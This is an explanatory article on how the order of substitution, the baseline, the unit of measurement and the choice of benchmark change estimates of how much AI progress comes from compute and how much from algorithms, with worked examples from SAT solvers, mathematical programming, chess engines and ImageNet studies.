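# How the choice of baseline and ordering changes the split of AI progress between compute and algorithms

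## Splitting AI progress between compute and algorithms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved since 2010 for two broad reasons. Developers have put more computation (compute) into training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. They have also made algorithmic progress, the term researchers use for any change that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Many estimates of algorithmic progress include better training data as well as better code. Splitting AI progress means giving compute and algorithms each a share of the improvement between an earlier system and a later one.

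Training compute has grown for several reasons. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI models, estimates that it has grown 4.4x a year since 2010 and attributes most of the growth to higher spending. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth into three parts. By its median estimates, each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. These medians multiply to about 3.6x, below the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI measured directly, because the records for each part have different gaps. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27 percent of the growth, more chips for about 41 percent, and longer runs for the remaining third.

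The sources of compute growth have different limits. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that leading language models will reach that length around 2027 if runs keep lengthening at the current rate. Developers could then use more chips to replace the growth that came from longer runs, or compute growth could slow.

Forecasters want the split partly because compute growth may slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, combines compute growth of about 4.5x a year with gains in algorithmic efficiency, for a total of more than 10x a year. If compute growth falls, the forecast depends on how much of that total came from algorithms and on whether algorithms can keep improving without compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that they cannot, since researchers need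 computing power to test ideas. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate.

The split also matters for policy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, argued that policymakers need measures of progress when they decide, for example, whether to fund more computing power for universities. Epoch AI adds the concern that if algorithms improve fast and are easy to copy, much smaller budgets will soon buy a capability that only the largest laboratories can afford today.

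### The basic quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation of six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Researchers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) often assumes 30 percent for that fraction. At 30 percent, ten chips with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP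 per second each would train the example model in about 4.6 days.

Loss is a model's average prediction error on text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 5 percent chance would have a loss of 3.0, and at 10 percent the loss would be 2.3. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the floor for its data at 1.9. Reducible loss is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the floor, so a model with a loss of 3.0 on that data has a reducible loss of 1.1.

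A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute, size or data. For a small modern transformer (the neural network design behind most current language models), Gundlach and colleagues fitted

reducible loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093),

where C is training compute in FLOP. The formula gives 2.26 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.83 at 10¹⁸. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 percent of whatever reducible loss is left.

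The compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in method in terms of compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare a model's performance at compute C with and without an enhancement. They then estimate C′, the compute that the unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. The gain is C′ divided by C. If the old method needs 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match what the new one achieves with 10²⁰, the gain is 5.

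Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks exceeds 20.

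Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of its growth. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their work because it applies a gain from one image task to the largest AI experiments of every kind.

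### One improvement, two answers

Suppose that a model makes errors on 40 percent of test questions. Its developers switch to a new method and also raise the compute budget, and errors fall to 10 percent. Suppose too that someone has tested both changes separately:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 28% |
| New method | 30% | 10% |

The error rate fell by 30 percentage points in all, from 40 to 10 percent. If the method changes first, the error rate drops to 30 percent, so the method accounts for 10 of the 30 points, or 33 percent. If compute changes first, the error rate drops to 28 percent, and the new method then lowers it to 10, so the method accounts for 18 points, or 60 percent. Both calculations are correct and use the same four measurements.

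The gap comes from the interaction, the part of a joint change that appears only when both factors change. Alone, the method removes 10 points and compute removes 12, for a total of 22, but together they remove 30. Neither factor produces the extra 8 points by itself, and a step-by-step accounting adds all 8 to the share of whichever factor changes last. The method's share is therefore 10 points if it changes first and 18 if it changes last, a difference equal to the interaction. With no interaction, both orders would give the same split.

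Erdil and Besiroglu ran into this problem when they tried to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. Three factors can be substituted in six orders, and each order can produce a different division. A common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order. In the table above, the method's Shapley value would be 14 of the 30 points.

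Historical data rarely cover all four cells. They usually cover only the top left, an old system with an old budget, and the bottom right, a new system with a new budget. Ho and colleagues point out that new algorithms and larger budgets have tended to arrive together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Researchers have to measure the other two cells by experiment or estimate them from a fitted curve, so the accuracy of the split depends on the accuracy of those values.

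### When order has no effect

There is one important case in which the problem disappears. Suppose that a new method cuts the compute needed for any given result by a factor of 5, whether the budget is tiny or enormous. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, the whole curve then moves left by the same distance. Effective compute is simply compute times 5, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

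log effective compute = log compute + log efficiency.

If the budget grows 100-fold and the method makes compute 5 times as effective, effective compute grows 500-fold. In base-10 logarithms, the budget contributes 2.0 and the method 0.7, so the method's share is 26 percent. Because the two factors multiply, this share is the same whichever change comes first. Epoch AI's division of compute growth among faster chips, more chips and longer runs doesn't depend on order either, because those three factors also multiply.

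Two conditions hold this result up, and it fails if either is missing.

The split can depend on order because of how progress is measured. Under the transformer scaling law above, reducible loss is 2.80 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The same hypothetical fivefold method lowers it to 2.41, a 100-fold increase in compute lowers it to 1.83, and both together lower it to 1.57. The method's share of the total reduction is 32 percent if it comes first and 21 percent if it comes last, even though its compute-equivalent gain is 5 in both cases. Each change removes less loss when it comes second because the curve flattens as compute grows. Taking the logarithm of reducible loss restores the method's 26 percent share in both orders, but this works only where reducible loss follows a simple power law, and it requires a good estimate of the loss floor.

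The other condition is that the method's gain must be the same at every level of compute. Suppose that a method is worth 2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 8x at 10²² FLOP. A developer who moves from the old method at the smaller budget to the new method at the larger one raises effective compute 800-fold, measured relative to the old method. If the method changes first, it contributes a factor of 2, or 10 percent of the logarithmic total. If it changes last, it contributes a factor of 8, or 31 percent. Taking logarithms does not remove this dependence on order, because the size of the method's gain depends on the amount of compute.

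Scale-dependent improvements occur in practice. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, usually helps larger models more. They did not try to measure this effect, and calculated each improvement's gain at the scale where its inventors had tested it. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements that lowered language models' training loss helped more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, so a single multiplier is its value at only one level of compute.

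### The choices behind an estimate

Order is therefore one of several choices an analyst makes before dividing credit between compute and algorithms, and published estimates differ on all of these choices.

The analyst has to pick a starting year or model. When Epoch AI moved the start of its compute analysis from 2018 back to 2017, its estimate of yearly growth in chip speed rose from 1.4x to 1.6x, though most of its other results barely changed. The choice of starting model can matter more than the choice of starting year if gains vary with scale. Comparisons that pass through an intermediate model must also be transitive, so the gain from A to B times the gain from B to C should equal the gain from A to C. For example, a 2x gain followed by a 3x gain should equal a 6x gain.

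The split can also depend on the budget or performance level at which two methods are compared. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's budget and ask how much compute the old method would need to match its performance. Gundlach and colleagues fix the old method's budget and ask how much less compute the new method would need. The two approaches give the same answer if the gain is constant, but different answers for the hypothetical method that is worth 2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 8x at 10²². At 10²² FLOP, the first approach gives 8x. If the gain rises smoothly as a power of compute, the second gives about 4.9x, because the new method matches the old one at a smaller budget, where its advantage is smaller.

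The unit of measurement can widen or narrow the disagreement between orders. Here is the method's share in the four-cell example under three units (log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones):

| Unit | Method changed first | Method changed last |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of error | 33% | 60% |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 21% | 74% |
| Log-odds of an error | 25% | 70% |

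Comparing gains as ratios can also mislead. In Hernandez and Brown's estimate, a 25-fold gain from algorithms looks negligible beside a 300,000-fold gain from compute, but it is 20 percent of the total when both are measured in logarithms. The measured gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, had a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks.

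The split also depends on what counts as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from algorithms that make better use of data, so their estimate of algorithmic progress includes both. Post-training techniques, which developers apply after the main training run, are another borderline case. If the total growth forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is treated as exactly 10x a year, of which compute contributes 4.5x, algorithms account for 35 percent of the logarithmic growth. The same work cites an informal estimate from Anthropic, an AI company, that post-training techniques add a further 3x a year. Counting those techniques as algorithmic progress raises algorithms' share to 56 percent.

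Some researchers abandon the two-way division. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits differences in performance among language models into four parts: scale, algorithmic progress shared by all developers, methods specific to one company, and a remainder specific to each model. Shared progress explains 3 to 10 percent of the differences, company-specific methods 14 to 34 percent, and the remainder 32 to 47 percent. Explaining why models differ from one another is not quite the same as explaining why they have improved over time. Reducing the four parts to compute and algorithms would also require deciding where the remainder belongs.

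## Old and new programs on old and new computers

Conventional software is easier to study than AI training because researchers can still test an old program if someone kept a copy and can get it to run. They can run the old program on a new computer and the new program on an old one, then measure all four cells of the earlier example instead of estimating two of them. They have done this, in whole or in part, for chess engines and solvers (programs that search for answers to logic or optimization problems). In these comparisons, hardware stands in for compute and software for algorithms.

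### A comparison with all four cells

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested programs that solve the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They ran six solvers, three from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

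On the old computer, at least one old solver succeeded on 87 problems. Replacing either the solvers or the computer with new ones raised the count to 124, and replacing both raised it to 198, a gain of 111. The new software accounts for 37 of those problems (33 percent) if it is introduced before the new hardware, and 74 (67 percent) if it is introduced after. Its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 50 percent.

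The range widens or narrows with the solvers compared:

| Solvers compared | Old software, old hardware | New software only | New hardware only | Both new | Software's share, changed first | Software's share, changed last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each group | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | 33% | 67% |
| Sum over each group | 158 | 281 | 240 | 573 | 30% | 80% |
| siege and Glucose | 37 | 106 | 93 | 188 | 46% | 63% |
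| Grasp and MapleSat19 | 73 | 77 | 76 | 195 | 3% | 98% |

In the last row, almost all of the gain comes from the interaction between the newer program and the newer computer. Grasp, from 1996, solved only three more problems on a computer 20 years newer. MapleSat19 won a major solver competition in 2019, but it barely beat Grasp on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suspected MapleSat19's data structures, search policies and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

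They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, mainly by comparing new software on the old machine with old software on the new one. Ho and colleagues read the result the same way. The comparison is a sound way to rank the two factors, because the factor that adds more when it changes first also adds more when it changes last. But it doesn't measure how much each contributed, and the table shows how much that can vary.

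The same experiment included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style. A preprocessor simplifies a formula before the search begins. Adding one to his basic backtracking solver lowered the count from 6 to 4 on the old computer, so a test on that computer alone would have made the preprocessor look useless. On the new computer, adding it raised the count from 4 to 45.

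The comparison left out some of the new machine's advantages. Every solver ran on a single core with at most 512 megabytes of memory, although the new server had 128 gigabytes. Fichte and colleagues found that raising the limit to one gigabyte made very little difference for the solvers they tried, but they excluded parallel solvers.

### When new programs do not run on old computers

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, could get results for only three of the four combinations of old and new programs and computers. They studied linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, and mixed-integer programming, which also requires some variables to be whole numbers. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020 on the same modern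 computer. On problems that both old and new solvers could solve within 24 hours, the new ones were about 9 times as fast for linear programs and about 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs.

Separate small tests found a hardware gain of about 20-fold. Multiplying this by the algorithmic gains gives a total speedup of about 180-fold for linear programming and 1,000-fold for mixed-integer programming. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42 percent of the progress in linear programming and 57 percent in mixed-integer programming.

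These shares come from measurements in only one order. Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain with old or unchanged code and the algorithmic gain on the new machine, which amounts to changing the hardware first. The other order requires running new solvers on the old machine, but modern 64-bit solvers do not run on a 32-bit Pentium III, so the study has no figure for that combination. If the new solvers' 50-fold advantage also existed on the old hardware, algorithms' share would be 57 percent in both orders. If the advantage there were only 25-fold, the share would fall to 47 percent with software changed first.

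The new solvers would probably have a smaller advantage on the old machine because they could use up to eight processor threads, while most of the old code used one, and because they also benefit from larger memory and newer processor instructions. However, one effect works in the opposite direction. Modern methods are designed to reduce the number of cases a solver has to search, while extra cores mainly help it search more cases at once. Koch and colleagues therefore describe recent hardware and algorithmic development as partly "non-synergistic".

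The hardware gain is also uncertain. In the first test, a linear programming code from around 2001 ran between 16 and nearly 47 times as fast on the new computer, depending on the problem. In the second, which used a different method, the gain averaged 20 times but halved when the machine was busy with other work. With a hardware gain of 10 instead of 20, algorithms' share of mixed-integer progress would rise from 57 to 63 percent.

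### Problems that old programs cannot finish

The 50-fold figure omits the problems on which algorithms made the most difference. In one standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, there were 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers finished those 149 in 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean). Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken, so the speed-up on these problems cannot be calculated.

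An analyst can assign each failure the full time limit, or a multiple of it as a penalty, but the result then depends on the rule. Koch and colleagues calculated the speed-up on this collection under several such rules. The last column below combines their figures with the 20-fold hardware gain:

| Time assigned to unsolved problems | Apparent speed-up | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour limit | 37 | 55% |
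| 24-hour limit | 335 | 66% |
| Ten times a 24-hour limit | 1,647 | 71% |
| One hundred times a 24-hour limit | 8,125 | 75% |

Koch and colleagues reject the larger numbers as arbitrary. They report the speed-up on problems that both old and new solvers could solve, and separately count the problems that only the new solvers could solve.

Counting solved problems avoids the undefined ratio but measures something different. Only 14 problems in the tests took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so with a two-hour limit, a machine 12 times as fast would have added only those 14. Faster hardware could therefore do little for the old programs by this measure. Hardware helped the old SAT solvers much more, raising their combined count from 87 to 124.

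A single problem can pass through several stages. When researchers published the very large linear program zib03 in 2008, no solver could handle it. In 2009 one solver finished it in 139 days, and later solvers on a bigger machine needed 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues call the progress in the first year infinite and the later speed-up 200-fold. They observe a similar pattern in mixed-integer problems, where better algorithms usually make a problem solvable, and algorithms and hardware then both speed it up until it is easy. After that, most gains come from hardware.

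### How test problems favor one side

The measured gain from software depends on which problems the testers choose, and a set of hard problems makes algorithms look more important than a set of easy ones. Koch and colleagues review an earlier comparison of two versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, released in 1997 and 2002. The newer version was about 12 times as fast over 758 problems, and 528 times as fast on those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours.

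Their own selection of problems probably also favors new solvers. They dropped many problems that had become too quick to time, and took most of the rest from benchmarks that include problems because they are hard for existing solvers. Developers had also tuned recent solvers on some of these benchmarks. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that were neither too easy for new solvers nor too hard for old ones. They rejected one early collection because a modern solver solved almost every problem in it in under a second, and avoided recent competition problems partly because many were too large for the old computer. They also left out three older solvers that each solved fewer than 20 problems on modern hardware, which strengthened the old team.

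Hernandez and Brown note that limiting search time makes early solvers look better than they were, because the limit cuts off their longest runs. They also point out that a benchmark showing rapid progress in linear programming was designed and analyzed by the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, who they say had an incentive to find large gains.

### Chess engines and the level of play

In chess, the analyst has to choose a level of play instead of a set of problems. Elo ratings measure that level from game results, and a larger rating gap means the stronger player wins more often. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware of its time, and the tester reduces the new engine's compute until the two are evenly matched. In the second,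 the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester increases the old engine's compute until it catches up.

The two matches can produce very different estimates of software progress. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1 percent of the old hardware to win the first match, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete in the second. The larger figure includes gains from adapting software to bigger computers, as well as improvements that would have helped on the old ones.

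*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* provides figures for the second match, using versions of the open-source engine Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Good consumer processors became about 8 times as fast over that period, and the old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Hardware therefore contributed three doublings and software five, which makes software's share of the eight doublings about 63 percent.

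The same post attributes 30 to 50 percent of the progress in Elo to compute, but it leaves the hardware gain out of the total. It divides the 189 points that the old version gained from an 8-fold faster processor by the rating gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on one list and 631 in matches between Stockfish versions. Those gaps compare engines on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain. If the two gains simply add, including the 189 points in the total lowers compute's share to 33 or 23 percent.

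The result also depends on how ratings are converted into compute. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) counts every 99 Elo points as a doubling of software efficiency. By that rule, the 379-point gap equals 14 times the compute and the 631-point gap equals 83 times, compared with the measured 32. A fixed rule is only an approximation, since one commenter on Christiano's post reported that doubling compute adds about 300 points at very small amounts of compute and only about 30 after ten or so doublings.

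In other chess comparisons, software accounts for a large share of progress. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that running new engines on old machines was worth about ten years of progress, or 100 to 1,000 times the compute. A forum post by Uski, in *Software vs hardware*, relays a Stockfish developer's estimate for 2010 to 2022. Top processors became about 10 times as fast, but someone with the 2010 engine and computer would have needed more than 4,000 times as long to match the 2022 combination. Software therefore contributed at least a 400-fold gain, or 72 percent of the total on a log scale. The period includes 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions and the engine's efficiency jumped.

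Tom Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022) reportedly finds the opposite, that hardware is about twice as important as software in chess. Each ranking could be right for different engines and levels of play. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) cites evidence that a modern program on a 1994 home computer would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, and that old programs also play much better on modern machines.

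### Grace's rule of thumb

Before any of these experiments, Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of total progress. Grace often lacked crossed measurements, so she subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total and attributed the rest to software. This method attributes the whole interaction between hardware and software to software if the hardware estimate comes from old programs, and none of it if the estimate comes from new programs.

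Chess programs' ratings had risen by about 50 points a year for four decades. Grace attributed about half of that to hardware but warned that the evidence was very noisy. Around the end of 2008, for example, one rating list moved to faster computers at the same time as a much stronger engine took the lead. The ratings jumped, and it is impossible to tell from the list alone how much each change contributed.

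The later measurements fit the rule unevenly:

| Comparison | Algorithms' gain as a percentage of hardware's |
|---|---|
| Linear programming, Koch and colleagues | 73% |
| Mixed-integer programming, Koch and colleagues | 131% |
| SAT, best of each group, software changed first | 50% |
| SAT, best of each group, software changed last | 200% |
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2021 | 167% |
| Stockfish, 2010 to 2022, Uski | at least 260% |

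The table is only a rough test because the SAT rows use counts of solved problems and the others use logarithms of speed. Linear programming falls within Grace's range, while mixed-integer programming and Stockfish exceed it. SAT is either at the bottom of the range or far above it, depending on the order. The rule looks too low for these cases, though Grace warned that fields attract attention when their algorithms improve quickly. AI Impacts, a research group that summarizes her findings, notes that they do not cover developments after 2013.

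### Why trained neural networks are harder to test

A solver or chess engine can use a faster computer's extra power as soon as it runs on one. A trained neural network only gives the same answers sooner, because training has already fixed what it can do. To measure an old method with new compute, researchers have to train a new model with the old method at the larger budget, choosing the model's size, data and training settings for a scale its inventors never used. A poor result may be due to the method or to those choices.

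Retraining a ten-year-old method with as much compute as a current leading model would also cost as much as training that model. If training compute grows 4.4x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a decade multiplies it by about 2.7 million. Smaller training runs are affordable, but they may miss gains that appear only at large scale.

Neural networks complicate the crossed design even in game playing, where it otherwise works well. Another commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a Go engine with a trained network, plays at a high amateur rank on a single processor core, which older engines could not do even on large clusters. But training such a network on 20-year-old computers would have been implausible. Running the finished engine on an old machine counts the compute used in play but not in training, so part of the gain from compute looks like a gain from software. Christiano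 wanted to exclude learned knowledge from his chess matches if producing it took more compute than the old engine's developers could have obtained.

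## Image recognition after AlexNet

Training a modern network to match a 2012 one takes far less compute than training a 2012 network on a modern compute budget. Hernandez and Brown therefore measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 categories. The score to match was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent, which means the right category was among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test images.

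They compared AlexNet with 15 later networks. For nearly all of them, they trained open-source versions with standard settings and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the collection before the network matched AlexNet. The designers of EfficientNet supplied the figures for their own network. The table lists each network that set a new record for efficiency, with dates from a summary by OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked:

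| Network | Date | Passes needed | Billions of operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Hardware became about 11 times as efficient over the same period, if it followed the original Moore's law. Together the two gains cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 480-fold, and algorithms account for 61 percent of the reduction on a logarithmic scale.

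The 44-fold figure depends on details of training. With the standard settings, many networks matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, when the program cut the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) tenfold. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. The figure also depends on how long AlexNet itself was trained. Its last 28 passes added only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, and stopping after 62 passes would have reduced the overall gain to 30-fold.

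### Easy and hard targets

Comparing networks by the compute they need to match AlexNet's accuracy can miss the main strength of later networks, which is reaching higher accuracy. VGG-11, a larger network from 2014, needed 38 percent more compute than AlexNet to match it, but when Hernandez and Brown trained both networks fully, VGG-11 reached 86.8 percent and AlexNet reached 79.0 percent. ResNet-50, from 2015, was only 2.2 times as efficient as AlexNet at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, but it went on to reach 92.8 percent.

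Harder targets favor algorithms, as harder test problems did for solvers. Suppose that with more compute, an old method's error rate falls toward a floor of 15 percent and a new method's toward a floor of 5 percent. At any given budget, both are the same distance above their floors, and that distance halves with every 32-fold increase in compute. To reach a target error rate T, the old method then needs ((T − 0.05) / (T − 0.15))⁵ times as much compute as the new one. The last column compares this gain with a 1,000-fold increase in compute, on a logarithmic scale:

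| Target error rate | New method's gain | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4 | 20% |
| 20% | 243 | 44% |
| 16% | 161,000 | 63% |
| 15% | infinite | 100% |

The methods are the same in every row. With a 40 percent target, the old method could have succeeded on a moderately larger budget, so the new method seems to matter little. With a 15 percent target, the old method would have failed on any budget, so all of the progress is attributed to algorithms.

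The starting point of the 44-fold estimate has a similar problem, because AlexNet was the first system to reach 79.1 percent and the estimate leaves out whatever algorithms helped it get there. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to match the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. For this reason, they think 44-fold may strongly underestimate algorithmic progress in image classification.

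In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks," Hernandez and Brown also tested a harder target, the 92.9 percent top-5 accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-50. They estimated that EfficientNet-b1 reached it with a tenth of the compute, which implies a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet-level accuracy. The agreement may be partly accidental, because OpenAI's summary lists the two training runs at 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days (a teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second sustained for a day). That is a 23-fold difference, which would imply a halving time of about 12 months.

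Erdil and Besiroglu estimated halving times for a wider range of targets. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's first guess and is about 63 percent for AlexNet:

| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The estimated pace therefore varies more than tenfold with the target, and nearly all of the change comes in the last row. The halving time shortens by less than a third between the 60 and 84 percent targets, then falls at 88 percent to an eighth of its value at 84 percent.

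### One curve for all the networks

Erdil and Besiroglu's main method does not depend on a single target. They collected published ImageNet results for more than a hundred networks, using at most three from each paper. They excluded later reimplementations of old networks, which might benefit from newer software. They also excluded networks designed by automated search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44-fold estimate.

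They then fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. C is a network's effective compute and D its effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The formula measures compute and the number of training images as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. AlexNet's predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7 percent, slightly below the recorded figure.

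The formula uses the date as its only measure of algorithmic quality. Two networks from the same year therefore count as having equally good algorithms, and any difference between them that compute and data do not explain counts as noise. Anything else that improved steadily over time, such as the quality of the training images, would also count as algorithmic progress.

The halving time follows from the coefficients of C. Halving the compute lowers C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, and each year of algorithmic progress raises it by 0.159. Progress therefore makes up for the lost compute in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and found an average of 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 months. Algorithms multiply effective compute by 10 every year at the short end of that interval and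 by 1.4 at the long end.

The formula also explains the sudden drop at the 88 percent target. Since accuracy is a product, the data factor sets a ceiling that accuracy cannot exceed, however much compute is used. With AlexNet's 1.28 million images, the ceiling is 86.7 percent using the methods of 2017 and does not reach 88 percent until about 2023. For targets just below the ceiling, even a tiny rise in it greatly reduces the compute needed, so the halving time is very short. Halving times calculated from the coefficients for 2017 and this data set match the first four rows of the table to within a tenth of a month.

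The tenfold range therefore seems to come largely from the shape of the curve near its ceiling. For a fixed number of images, the ceiling rises only through the coefficient 0.019, whose interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not clearly show that the ceiling rises at all. The general argument about hard targets still holds, but these figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

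Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but this explains little of the gap, because their own table has a halving time of 7.7 months at a target slightly below AlexNet's level. The second is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, which may have hidden some of the progress since 2012. Better initial settings could have this effect, and Hernandez and Brown say their version of AlexNet probably had them. Faster software libraries are a less convincing explanation, because they mostly perform the same operations in less time and both studies try to count operations. The choice of networks may also matter. As Epoch AI points out in its summary of the work, the interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16, so the two estimates may not disagree.

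### Six orders of substitution

Erdil and Besiroglu divided an improvement in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data by using the fitted formula to calculate Shapley values over the six possible orders.

Suppose that a hypothetical network from 2020 uses 1,000 times AlexNet's compute and 100 times its data. The fitted formula predicts these accuracies:

| | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times the compute |
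|---|---|---|
| 2012 methods, AlexNet's data | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| 2012 methods, 100 times the data | 62.9% | 77.8% |
| 2020 methods, AlexNet's data | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| 2020 methods, 100 times the data | 80.9% | 86.8% |

The contributions to C add up to 0.889 + 1.272 + 1.064 = 3.225, and the contributions to D add up to 1.783 + 0.152 + 0.290 = 2.225. The last value is therefore σ(3.225) × σ(2.225) = 0.962 × 0.902 = 0.868.

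Accuracy rises by 26.1 points from the old network to the new one. The amount due to algorithms depends on when they change:

| Order of change | Accuracy before and after algorithms change | Algorithms' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, compute, data | 60.7 to 78.4 | 17.7 points |
| Algorithms, data, compute | 60.7 to 78.4 | 17.7 points |
| Compute, algorithms, data | 75.0 to 84.0 | 9.0 points |
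| Data, algorithms, compute | 62.9 to 80.9 | 18.0 points |
| Compute, data, algorithms | 77.8 to 86.8 | 9.0 points |
| Data, compute, algorithms | 77.8 to 86.8 | 9.0 points |

Algorithms' share of the improvement therefore ranges from 34 to 69 percent. Their Shapley value is the average of the six contributions, 13.4 points, or 51 percent. By the same calculation, the Shapley values are 10.1 points (39 percent) for compute and 2.6 points (10 percent) for data, and the three values add up to the whole improvement.

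The general formula gives the same average without listing every order. For factor i among n factors, it is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

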